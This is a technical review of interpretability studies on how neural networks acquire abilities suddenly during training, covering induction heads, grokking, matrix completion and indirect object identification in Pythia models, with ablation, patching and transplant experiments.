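Olsson and colleagues ran their ablations only on small models, which had one to six layers with 12 heads per layer. They trained each size both with and without MLPs for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They removed one head at a time and repeated the test at different points in training. The twelve models have 504 heads between them, so the reported total of more than 50,000 ablations comes to about 100 per head.

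Their main method, pattern-preserving ablation, works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a text and record where every head attends.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all later heads to attend to the same places as before.
3. Compare the losses, token by token, over 10,000 texts.

Step 2 removes the head's output from the residual stream, along with anything later heads would have copied from it, but keeps its effect on later heads' attention patterns. The result is easy to interpret in a model without MLPs because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the logits are almost a sum of contributions from different heads. The ablation subtracts the terms that involve the chosen head.

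Pattern-preserving ablation gives incomplete evidence about when the mechanism formed, because it measures the induction head's contribution but largely misses the previous-token head's. The previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by determining where the induction head attends, and the ablation leaves that attention pattern unchanged.

In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing them makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

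To link the heads to the transition itself, the researchers also recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change. They compared these changes with those caused by ablating a head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes went in opposite directions, so removing the heads resembled undoing the phase change.

The construction view predicts these results, but the timing of the ablation effects is less informative than it looks. Before the window, the model had at most 0.15 nats of in-context learning to lose, so no ablation could have reduced the score by much. Excluded loss avoided this problem in modular addition because it measured performance on training pairs, which the model already predicted perfectly. The prefix-matching score also avoids it and rose in the same window, so it is better evidence that working induction heads were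 absent earlier.

There is little doubt about what the mature heads do. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test in which his group replaced each head's attention in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised version. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head had caused. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer matches added another 10%.

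Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models but only medium in all others. In models with MLPs, an ablation can overstate or understate a head's importance. Removing a head may disrupt an MLP simply by changing its usual input, which makes the head look more important than it is. An MLP that draws on two heads may also work well enough with one, which hides the importance of the head that was removed.

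They also raise the possible confound that the window is when a model first learns to pass information from one layer's heads to another's. Many mechanisms that need two layers would then form together, and the effects of all of them would be attributed to induction heads. The candidate mechanism would still be built during the transition, but it would be only one of many built then.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all induction heads at once and tested whether the models could still learn to predict synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This supports a causal role for induction heads in larger models, but it doesn't show when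 the heads acquired that role.

### Filling in missing numbers

A smaller task allows a cleaner comparison of a model before and after a transition. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in missing numbers in 7 × 7 tables. Each table had rank 2, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, so the visible numbers usually determine the missing ones. In the simpler case of rank 1, all rows are multiples of one another, so if one row is (1, 2, 3) and another is (2, ?, 6), the missing number is 4.

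The network had four layers with eight heads each. It saw tables with about 30% of the numbers hidden and had to output the whole table, and the loss was the average squared error. It trained for 50,000 steps, with 256 new tables at each step. The loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply. Because the network never trained repeatedly on a fixed set of tables, this transition cannot be explained by the cleanup of memorised answers, as it might be in grokking.

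Gopalani and colleagues compared a checkpoint from step 4,000 with the final one. The early network copied the visible numbers and output zero for the missing ones. To confirm that it was copying, they replaced the "missing" marker with an ordinary number such as 0.44, and the network returned roughly 0.44. The early network's error on missing numbers was 0.2236, close to the expected squared error of 2/9 (about 0.222) from always outputting zero on tables like these.

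They then ablated attention in both checkpoints by forcing every head to attend equally to all 49 positions. This is milder than setting the outputs to zero, because each head still outputs an average over the positions, but it stops the heads from selecting particular ones.

| Checkpoint | Numbers | Squared error, intact | Squared error, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | Missing | 0.2236 | 0.2236 |
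| Step 4,000 | Visible | 0.00034 | 0.00032 |
| Step 50,000 | Missing | 0.0128 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000 | Visible | 0.00009 | 0.0037 |

Ablating all 32 heads did not change the early network's answers for missing numbers. In the mature network, it raised the error almost back to its plateau level. Many of the mature heads attended to particular rows or columns, and some skipped rows with missing entries. Ablating only the most important group, which had nine heads, raised the error on missing numbers from 0.0142 to 0.1885.

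Activation patching on the mature network gave a similar result. The researchers ran the network on a table X and saved the outputs of its attention heads. They then ran it on the same table with every sign reversed, replacing the attention heads' outputs with the saved ones. The network filled in the missing numbers with values close to the answers for X (squared error 0.014) and far from those for the reversed table (0.807). The information needed to fill in the gaps therefore passes almost entirely through attention. The same test would reveal little about the early network, because it answers zero for both tables.

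The weight transplant is harder to interpret. Gopalani and colleagues copied the mature query, key and value matrices of every head into the early network. The error on missing numbers stayed at 0.2246, while the error on visible ones rose from 0.00034 to about 0.005. They take this as further evidence that attention has little effect at that stage. But the transplanted heads may have failed because other parts of the network were not ready. Heads that pick out rows and columns depend on information about each number's position in the table, and the position embeddings did not group by column until step 20,000 or later. Shuffling these embeddings in the mature network raised the error on missing numbers to 0.5687. The experiment also kept the early network's output matrices. The transplant therefore shows that mature attention weights were not enough on their own to reduce the error on missing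 numbers, as one would expect if several parts of the mechanism had yet to form.

However, the embeddings that represent the numbers themselves were close to their final arrangement well before the drop. Gopalani and colleagues point out that copying also needs these embeddings. The network could have learned them for copying and reused them later, without having begun to form the mechanism that fills in gaps.

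In another experiment, the researchers reset one kind of component to random values, froze all the others at their final values, and trained only that component. The MLPs and the number embeddings learned steadily, with no plateau. The attention layers and the position embeddings again went through a plateau and a sudden drop, which for the position embeddings came only just before step 40,000. Attention therefore improves abruptly even when the other components are already trained, so their unfinished training can't be the only cause of the plateau.

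A variant of the task supports this. Gopalani and colleagues also trained a small model to read the incomplete table and then write out the complete one from left to right. In this version, even copying needs attention, because the visible number is at an earlier position in the sequence, and the loss dropped suddenly when the model learned to copy. In both versions, the drop came when the heads learned which positions to attend to, although the resulting ability was different.

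### A grokking task with almost no warning

Grokking provided the best evidence for gradual growth, so it matters whether the same measures give the same result on another task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) applied them to parity matching. An MLP with four hidden layers of 128 units received two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and had to decide whether they matched, meaning both were even or both were odd. The training set contained 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

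The measures are simpler here than in modular addition. Lin and Wang arranged the network's outputs for all pairs in a 48 × 48 grid and subtracted their average. The correct rule forms a checkerboard on this grid:

R(i, j) = (−1)^i × (−1)^j / 48

They multiplied the two grids entry by entry and summed the results to get a, the strength of the checkerboard in the network's outputs. The grid a × R is the part of the outputs that follows the rule. It adds the same amount to every matching pair and subtracts that amount from every other pair. The amount is half the difference between the network's average output on matching pairs and its average output on other pairs. To calculate restricted loss, they kept only this part and the overall average, then measured the loss on test pairs. For excluded loss, they removed this part and measured the loss on training pairs.

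This design meets the objection from hindsight. Nobody has to choose the checkerboard from the finished network, because the task itself determines it.

Lin and Wang applied the measures to four runs that showed clear grokking. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. They evaluated the network every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead amounts to about two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling until around the time of generalisation and then rose, without the long early rise seen in modular addition.

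They also measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity followed the checkerboard. That share was close to zero throughout the plateau and rose as the test loss fell. The rule was therefore not already present in that layer during the plateau and merely failing to reach the output.

The same kinds of measurement that supported gradual growth support construction here. But these runs are atypical for the task. Of 1,000 networks, only 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those met the criteria for the main analysis. The criteria required a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and reaching 60% test accuracy, followed by a fast rise. Choosing runs with long plateaus and sharp transitions makes sense for studying grokking, but it could favour runs where little happens before the transition.

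### Would a closer look turn construction into growth?

Someone who thinks the mechanism grows gradually can reply that it looks newly built only because the checkpoints are too far apart or the measurements are too crude.

The complaint about checkpoints is fair for the large models of Olsson and colleagues, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at intervals that doubled every time. In the four smaller models of this group, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls within the phase change. A mechanism that grew for a billion tokens before the jump might not show up. The researchers call the coincidence less surprising for this reason. But the complaint doesn't apply to the models in which they ran the ablations, which had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. In those models, the heads' contribution still began at the start of the phase change.

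Matrix completion has a wide gap between checkpoints too. The ablation at step 4,000 came about 11,000 steps before the drop, so attention could have begun to matter at any time in between. But Gopalani and colleagues repeated their copying test at step 14,000, only about 1,000 steps before the drop. If attention had started to fill in missing numbers, even weakly, the network's answers should have begun to move away from zero, but their average squared distance from zero fell from 0.0003 at step 4,000 to 0.000016 at step 14,000. A typical answer was then about 0.004 in size, while the true numbers were typically about 0.47. With answers so close to zero, an ablation could have removed almost nothing. Any growth that affected the output must have happened in the last thousand steps or so.

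More checkpoints can also show the order in which a mechanism's parts form without showing that the whole mechanism grew gradually. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* cites theoretical work on how an induction head can emerge after three steps of gradient descent. A checkpoint after each step would show three stages, but not that a weak version of the whole head had existed from the start.

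The complaint about measurements has more force, and Lin and Wang provide the best support for it. Besides measuring checkpoints, they tested how the network responded to small disturbances during training. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, let training continue, and recorded the delay:

delay = epoch of generalisation with the disturbance − epoch of generalisation without it

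In one run, the network had fitted its training pairs by epoch 375. Changing the weight decay before about epoch 5,000 moved generalisation earlier or later in no consistent order. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, a clear order emerged, with larger increases in weight decay making the network generalise earlier and larger decreases making it generalise later. Test accuracy was still at chance then and didn't reach 90% for about another 4,000 epochs. The overall size of the weights hardly changed during the plateau, so slow shrinkage doesn't explain the order. The same order appeared before generalisation in other runs and in two other tasks, including a form of modular addition.

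Later disturbances also had less influence on which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang tested this by averaging the parameters of the disturbed and undisturbed networks in different proportions, taking each network when it first reached 95% test accuracy. After an early disturbance, the averaged networks often performed much worse than the two originals, which suggests that training had found separate solutions. After a late disturbance, they performed about as well as the originals. Which solution the network would reach therefore seems to have become largely settled during the plateau, leaving mainly the timing open to change.

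So the network was changing during the plateau in a way that restricted and excluded loss missed, but this change should not be called a hidden mechanism. An ablation measures what a checkpoint can do as it stands, whereas a change in weight decay affects thousands of later updates and so measures how training will continue from that checkpoint. A network can be on a settled course towards the parity rule without yet using it for any of its answers, and the flat restricted loss suggests that this one was. The result supports gradual preparation, which is compatible with a mechanism that forms late.

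These measurements could miss parts of the mechanism more easily than the complete mechanism. To match parities, a network could first determine whether each number is even and then compare the results. If it had learned only to classify each number separately, the checkerboard would still be absent from its outputs and its last hidden layer, so both tests would miss what it had learned. The prefix-matching score would similarly miss a previous-token head that formed before the induction head. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the complete mechanism was not working before the transition, but much weaker evidence that training had to build every part of it from scratch.

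## The case that the transition shifts the balance between mechanisms

The experiments so far test whether a single mechanism was working before the jump. But a model's output is the sum of contributions from many components, and some of them may favour a wrong answer. A score can stay flat or even fall while a useful computation grows, if a harmful one grows faster. On this view, each computation should be tested for separately.

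The most detailed evidence comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin studied this task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their October 2026 paper extends *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper from earlier that year.

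### Accuracy falls below chance

Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest forced-choice accuracy the floor. The two smaller models reach it at step 2,000 of 143,000, and the largest reaches it at step 1,000. Accuracy there is 0.317 and 0.293 in the smaller models and 0.363 in the largest, so each model chooses "John" on roughly two prompts in three.

The models were still improving at language in general. On a fixed sample of Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip is easy to miss in ordinary use because, at the floor, the 160M model gives "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%, and its top prediction is some other word on nearly 99% of prompts.

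The dip appears across training runs and sets of sentences. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine other 160M runs, which differed in random seed, data order or initial parameters, and its lowest point averaged 27.7%. On 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax, accuracy at the lowest point was lower still, between 3% and 15%.

### Patching the second mention

To find where in the prompt the error arose, Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of the 12-layer 160M model. They took the replacement from the same position in a matched sentence where someone else gives the drink ("Alice gave a drink to").

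At the floor, the state at the second mention was harmful, and this patch raised the logit difference by 0.953, from −0.753 to +0.200, so on average the model now preferred the right name. At maturity, that state had become essential, and the same patch lowered the logit difference by 4.123, from 3.790 to −0.333.

They repeated the test with a random vector of the same length in place of the state from the other sentence, and also applied it at other positions:

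| Position | Replacement | Change at the floor | Change at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of "John" | State from matched sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention of "John" | Random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of "John" | Random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | Random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John" | Random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

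Only the effect of patching the second mention changes sign. But a random vector there has almost exactly the same effect as the matched state, so the patch works by destroying whatever the second mention carries, and the new name adds almost nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the harmful content was the name itself, the fact that it had occurred before, or something else stored at that position.

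Destroying the state at the first mention helps by about 2 at both checkpoints, so the mature model apparently still draws some preference for "John" from it, but something now outweighs that preference.

The workshop paper reported almost the same reversal (+0.94 and −4.13), and patching a different position had exactly zero effect. The random replacements are a better check than this control, which is weak if the position comes before the second mention. The two sentences are identical up to that point, so the patch would change nothing.

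The workshop paper also suggested that the model had detected the repetition but could not yet suppress the repeated name. A linear classifier could read the repetition from the state at the second mention with 99% accuracy during the dip, though it also reached about 89% on an untrained model. But a classifier can pick up information that has no effect on the answer. In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the residual stream that separates repeated names from new ones, and subtracted it at the 160M floor. If this direction had caused the error, subtracting it should have raised the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much.

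Another possibility is that the model gives a name an extra boost when its two mentions match. Let z₁₁ be the logit of a name that appears at both subject positions, z₁₀ and z₀₁ its logit when it appears only at the first or only at the second, and z₀₀ its logit when it appears at neither. The extra boost is then

I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

The value was −1.052 at the 160M floor and negative in every other model tested, so two mentions together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

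### The heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads responsible. They replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement raised both the probability of the correct name and a stricter score:

three-name margin = logit(correct name) − the larger of logit(repeated name) and logit(unrelated name)

Including the unrelated name, which does not occur in the prompt, guards against interventions that merely swap one wrong name for another. The surviving heads were ranked on separate prompts, and the set was then frozen. It contained 21 of 144 heads in the official 160M model, 17 of 384 at 410M and 22 of 128 at 1B. In a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, it contained 12 of 144.

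The obvious next test would replace these heads' outputs with their outputs on another prompt. But that prompt has names of its own, and inserting one of them could weaken "John" simply by adding a competitor. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this with what they call control-mean replacement:

1. Run the model on prompts in which no name repeats, covering many names in both orders.
2. Average each selected head's output at the final token over all these prompts. This gives one fixed vector per head, which is not tied to any particular name.
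3. Run the model on new prompts in which a name does repeat, with different names and sentence templates, and replace each selected head's output with its fixed vector.

The logit difference improved at every floor, by 0.804 in the official 160M model, 0.285 at 410M, 0.381 at 1B and 0.180 in the separately trained model. The gain is about as large as the model's preference for the repeated name at 160M but only about 40% as large at 410M, so other components probably contribute to the error at 410M. These comparisons are rough because the two quantities come from different prompts. The three-name margin also rose in all four models, but its confidence interval excluded zero only in the official 160M and 410M models.

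Many heads attend to names, so replacing any similar group might have the same effect. To check, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. In the official 160M model, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference on this test's prompts by 1.092, compared with 0.056 for the best comparison set. In the separately trained model, the corresponding figures were 0.319 and 0.316. The evidence for a distinctive group of harmful heads is therefore very strong in the official model but marginal in the other.

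A head can be harmful without copying, so Dahiya and Blondin tested for copying by changing what the selected heads read at the first mention. A head's value vector at a position carries the information it can copy from there. They replaced those vectors with ones from a prompt that had a different name in that place, and left the second mention and the rest of the prompt unchanged. At the official 160M floor, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The other models showed the same pattern, though at 1B the changes were only −0.364 and +0.417. Heads that simply boosted whichever name was repeated would have kept boosting it, so these results are good evidence that the heads copy the name they read.

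### The head that later suppresses it

In the mature models, some heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name. At each model size, Dahiya and Blondin chose the one whose ablation hurt performance most. At 160M, this is the head described earlier, and removing it reduces the model's preference for the correct name by 70%. Removing its counterparts at 410M and 1B lowers the logit difference by 1.76 and 1.59, but accuracy remains at 0.90 and 0.99.

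They then traced the same head back through training. For the 160M model, the table gives the share of the head's attention from the final token that goes to the second mention, and the head's direct effect on the repeated name's logit.

| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
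| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head barely attends to the second mention when accuracy is at its floor, but attends to it strongly a thousand steps later, as accuracy recovers. Its effect on the logit develops more slowly. At 410M, attention rises from 0.062 to 0.722 over those thousand steps, but the effect on the logit reaches only −0.246, about 12% of its final value. The 1B model shows the same contrast between the floor and the last checkpoint, but Dahiya and Blondin measured no checkpoints in between.

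Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen at the 160M floor raised the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, and accuracy from 0.317 to 0.363. If the early head had been a weaker version of the mature one, as the gradual view would predict, amplifying it should have helped more. The early head was therefore not yet doing the same job as the mature one.

Attention, projections and ablations are hard to compare, so Dahiya and Blondin also applied the same intervention to the copying heads and to a separately chosen group of mature suppressing heads. In the separately trained 160M model, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, but the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000. Accuracy in that model reached its floor at step 2,850, so it began to recover more than 3,000 steps before the suppressing heads became reliably helpful. Dahiya and Blondin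 (2026) list a checkpoint every 200 steps over this period in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, so wide spacing between checkpoints can't explain the gap. Either the suppressing heads began to help while their effect was still too weak to measure reliably, or something else started the recovery.

### Moving the mature head into the early model

Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head's mature parameters into the early model at the floor to see whether the head's later learning would have been enough to correct that model.

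| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference with the transplanted head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Logit difference at maturity | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| Share of gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Share closed by eight random heads instead | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy with the transplanted head | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |

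At every model size, a single head, out of 144, 384 or 128, reverses the model's average preference. The early model must therefore already have supplied that head with usable inputs, even though its own version of the head did not use them.

The random-head control transplants eight heads rather than one, which favours the control, but Dahiya and Blondin excluded the twenty heads that contribute most directly to the correct name. Some of those excluded heads do help. At 410M, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9% to 88.1% when the transplant also included eight heads that promote the correct name. The control shows that mature parameters don't help in every location, but it doesn't show that the suppressing head is the only one that helps.

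The activation graft has a fairer control because it compares one head with one other head. Inserting the mature head's output into the 160M floor model improved the logit difference by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for a head with output of similar size. At 410M the changes were +0.752 and −0.351. The mature head's gains are much smaller than those from the transplants (1.602 and 2.578), probably because the transplanted head works from the early model's own internal states, so its output suits them better.

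### One computation active, another nearly absent

When accuracy was lowest, the copying heads were already active and doing harm, while the suppressing head did almost nothing. This only partly fits a pure shift of balance. Ablating the copying heads immediately improves the score, as that account predicts, but the account also requires the suppressing head to have been working early on and outweighed by the copying heads, which it was not. The balance shifted because training built a new component to counter an old one. Someone who examined only the suppressing head would therefore conclude that the mechanism was new, while someone who examined only the copying heads would find a computation that was active well before accuracy recovered.

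The two sides partly overlap. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the heads that earlier work assigned to the mature IOI circuit in Pythia 160M. Three of the 21 early copying heads are on that list, two as heads that move the correct name to the output and one as a head that helps to steer them away from the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin also found that the copying set as a whole became useful later in this model's training. "Rival" therefore describes only what these heads do at the floor.

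### Sparse and dense subnetworks in grokking

In modular addition, the memorised solution hid the algorithm until weight decay shrank the memorised solution. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes a similar competition between groups of neurons. The network receives 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them, learning which three from the training examples. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and trains on 1,000 examples. It fits these examples early in training, then suddenly generalises much later.

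Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons that the network's predictions depended on by removing neurons one at a time, starting with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the network depended on far more neurons than it did afterward, when only six or eight of the 1,000 remained in each of five runs. Giving each combination of three signs its own neuron takes eight neurons, and the researchers found a variant that needs only six.

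Tracing the final 6 or 8 neurons back through training showed that their weights were about as large as the other neurons' until shortly before the transition, when they grew rapidly while most others decayed. At the transition, this small group came to reproduce the full network's predictions on its own, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

Merrill and colleagues call this competition, and the change in which group controls the output supports them. However, their isolation test measures how often the small group agrees with the full network, not how often it is correct. Before the transition, the full network was only guessing on test examples, so a small group that already gave correct answers would have scored badly. The late growth in the weights is better evidence that the group was not yet working, but it suggests that the group was still being built as much as it suggests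 a shift in balance. Merrill and colleagues limit their conclusion to "a specific setting".

### Two strategies that share a layer

Competing mechanisms can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two labelled images and then a third image to label, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. The network can find the matching image and copy its label (in-context learning), or it can memorise which label belongs to each class and use the context only to narrow the choice to two.

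Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to see which strategy was dominant. A network that learns from the context then gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the original. In-context learning dominated first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then memory became dominant.

The researchers located the change by moving whole layers between checkpoints. Giving every checkpoint the second layer and output matrix from the end of training hardly changed its behaviour, except during the initial plateau. When they fixed the embedding and first layer at one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The shift therefore took place in the first layer, while the second layer served both strategies. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending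 to the current one.

Sharing a layer helped in-context learning form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with reshuffled labels, which made memorising them useless, and it learned very slowly. When they clamped its second layer to weights from a mature network that relied on memory, it learned quickly. That mature network had passed through a period of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with weights from a network that had only ever learned to memorise. This also worked, but only with weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

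They summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model:

loss = (error of strategy 1 + μ) × (error of strategy 2) + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

Strategy 1 stands for in-context learning and needs three vectors, a, b and c. Strategy 2 stands for memory and needs d, b and c. The strategies cooperate by sharing b and c but compete through the last term, which penalises keeping both a and d. A positive μ makes strategy 2 better in the long run, but d takes longer to learn because it has 160 entries, while a has 20. In simulations, strategy 1 appears first and then fades, as in the real network, but it persists when μ is zero. Singh and colleagues tested this prediction by making the matching image in the context identical to the query image, which makes in-context learning easier. In-context learning then persisted in the real network as well.

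A competing mechanism's effect on a saved checkpoint can differ from its effect on training. Ablating the memory strategy at an early checkpoint might improve in-context answers, even though preventing that strategy from ever forming could have delayed in-context learning.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) adds that competition between two subcircuits can make the outcome abrupt. A small early lead can decide which subcircuit the network develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, models either formed an induction head or memorised, with few cases in between.

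### How far the IOI account extends

Dahiya and Blondin claim the full sequence, copying first and suppression later, only for the three Pythia models. Their evidence from other models is partial. In two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford, early processing of the repeated name was harmful at step 1,500, and ablating the head that later does the suppressing changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. In OLMo, the effect of patching the second mention also changed sign, from +0.045 early in training to −5.137 at maturity, but the early effect is tiny.

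The pattern extends to some other tasks. When a model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a later year, at all three Pythia sizes patching the token "23" helps early in training and hurts at maturity. The 410M model shows this reversal even though its early accuracy is already 0.553, so a component's effect can reverse without any dip in the score. Subject–verb agreement is an exception, because patching a distracting noun between the subject and the verb has a small positive effect throughout training.

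The experiments also do not establish why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may be useful only once the model has a pathway that promotes the repeated name, or that the training data may determine the order. They have some evidence that data can produce the dip. In a toy task, 90% to 98% of examples required a network to output the last of three symbols, and the rest required the middle symbol whenever the first and last were the same. All ten networks fell below chance on the rarer rule before learning it, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol changed sign. But these results show only that such a mixture is sufficient to produce the dip, and the researchers did not examine whether the networks use anything like Pythia's copying heads.

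The models are also small, and the sentences are artificial. Dahiya and Blondin say that to settle the order of events, researchers would have to change either the data or how copying develops during training, and then measure the effect on suppression.

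## Whether parts that do not yet work together count as a mechanism

When Dahiya and Blondin gave early Pythia models a mature suppressing head, the models began to prefer the correct name, so they must already have contained usable inputs for that head. On the gradual view, those inputs are the first half of the mechanism, while on the construction view there is no mechanism until suppression occurs. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects which experiment to choose, because ablation can't detect a part if the other part it needs is missing.

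### A mechanism made of two parts

Suppose that a mechanism has two parts in series, as induction does, and that it adds the following amount to the score for the right answer:

contribution = u × v

Here u and v are the strengths of the two parts, and both equal 1 at maturity. If both are 0.3 at an early checkpoint, the contribution uv is 0.09. Ablating either part sets its strength to zero, which removes only 0.09, and the isolation test also measures only 0.09. Giving the early model a mature v raises the contribution to 0.3, but it would add nothing if u were 0.

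The table compares five early models. The last two columns give the contribution after a transplant.

| u | v | Contribution | Lost by ablating either part | With a mature v | With a mature u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives the same result for a model with two weak parts as for one with a nearly finished part and a very weak one. It also can't distinguish a model with only one part, nearly finished, from a model with neither. Transplants distinguish all of these cases.

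However, the effects of transplants are not additive. If both parts start at 0.3, a mature u adds 0.21 and a mature v adds 0.21, but the two together add 0.91. The share of the gap that a transplant closes is therefore not the part's share of the mechanism. Ablation in the mature model instead overstates each part's share, because removing either one destroys the whole contribution.

With three parts, the contribution is u × v × w. If each is at 0.3, the mechanism contributes only 0.027. Transplanting one mature part raises this to 0.09, and transplanting two raises it to 0.3. A single transplant can therefore appear to fail even though every part is almost a third of the way to maturity.

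### How three slow parts produce a sudden jump

The product also affects how quickly the parts learn. Suppose that training minimises the loss

loss = ½(1 − uvw)²

Gradient descent changes each part in proportion to how much that change would reduce the loss. For u, the rate is

rate of change of u = vw(1 − uvw)

While v and w are small, their product is tiny, so u grows very slowly. The same holds for v and w, since the growth of each part depends on the product of the other two. All three therefore speed up together.

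The next table shows how long this takes, in arbitrary units, if every part that has to be learned starts at 0.01 and the rest are fixed at 1.

| Parts to be learned | Time until the contribution reaches 10% | Further time until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98.0 | 2.0 |

The contribution takes about two time units to rise in every case, but the delay before the rise grows from almost nothing to 98 units. With three parts, each part has reached only 0.02 after 50 units and 0.1 after 90. The contribution is still 0.001 at 90 units, but it is above 0.9 at 100.

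All three parts in this example exist from the start and follow the same smooth rule throughout, although each one speeds up near the end as the others become strong enough to make it useful. At 90 units, every part is ten times stronger than at the start, which fits the gradual growth view, but the mechanism contributes a thousandth of its final amount, which fits the construction view.

### Three subcircuits in an induction head

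Before their group's study of competing strategies, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) looked for this kind of dependence in a real network. They used a similar two-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, and a similar task of labelling a third character image from two labelled ones. Unlike in the later study, they drew new labels at random for every sequence, so the network had to copy the answer from the context.

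Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, because the network was choosing at random between the two labels in its context. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads formed in the second layer. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels absent from its training data.

Several of these heads did the same job. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head alone achieved 98%. The effects of heads that do the same job roughly add, while the effects of parts in series roughly multiply. Ablation can understate the importance of both. An experimenter can test a redundant head by switching off the others, but testing a part in series requires the other parts to work.

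To avoid the redundancy, Singh and colleagues studied a version of the network with only the strongest second-layer head active. They divided its computation into five steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. The induction head reads its query, key and value from the right directions in the residual stream.
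4. It matches the query to a key, and so attends to the correct label.
5. It copies that label to the output.

They then used clamping to find which steps held the others back. In each run, they trained the network from scratch but replaced certain activations with ideal values at every update, while gradient descent adjusted the rest of the network. To clamp the matching step, for example, they forced the induction head to put all its attention on the correct label, so the network only had to learn to copy that label.

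| Clamped to ideal values | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1, in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
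| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |
| Steps 1 and 2, and copying the label | Matching | Closer to an exponential fall |

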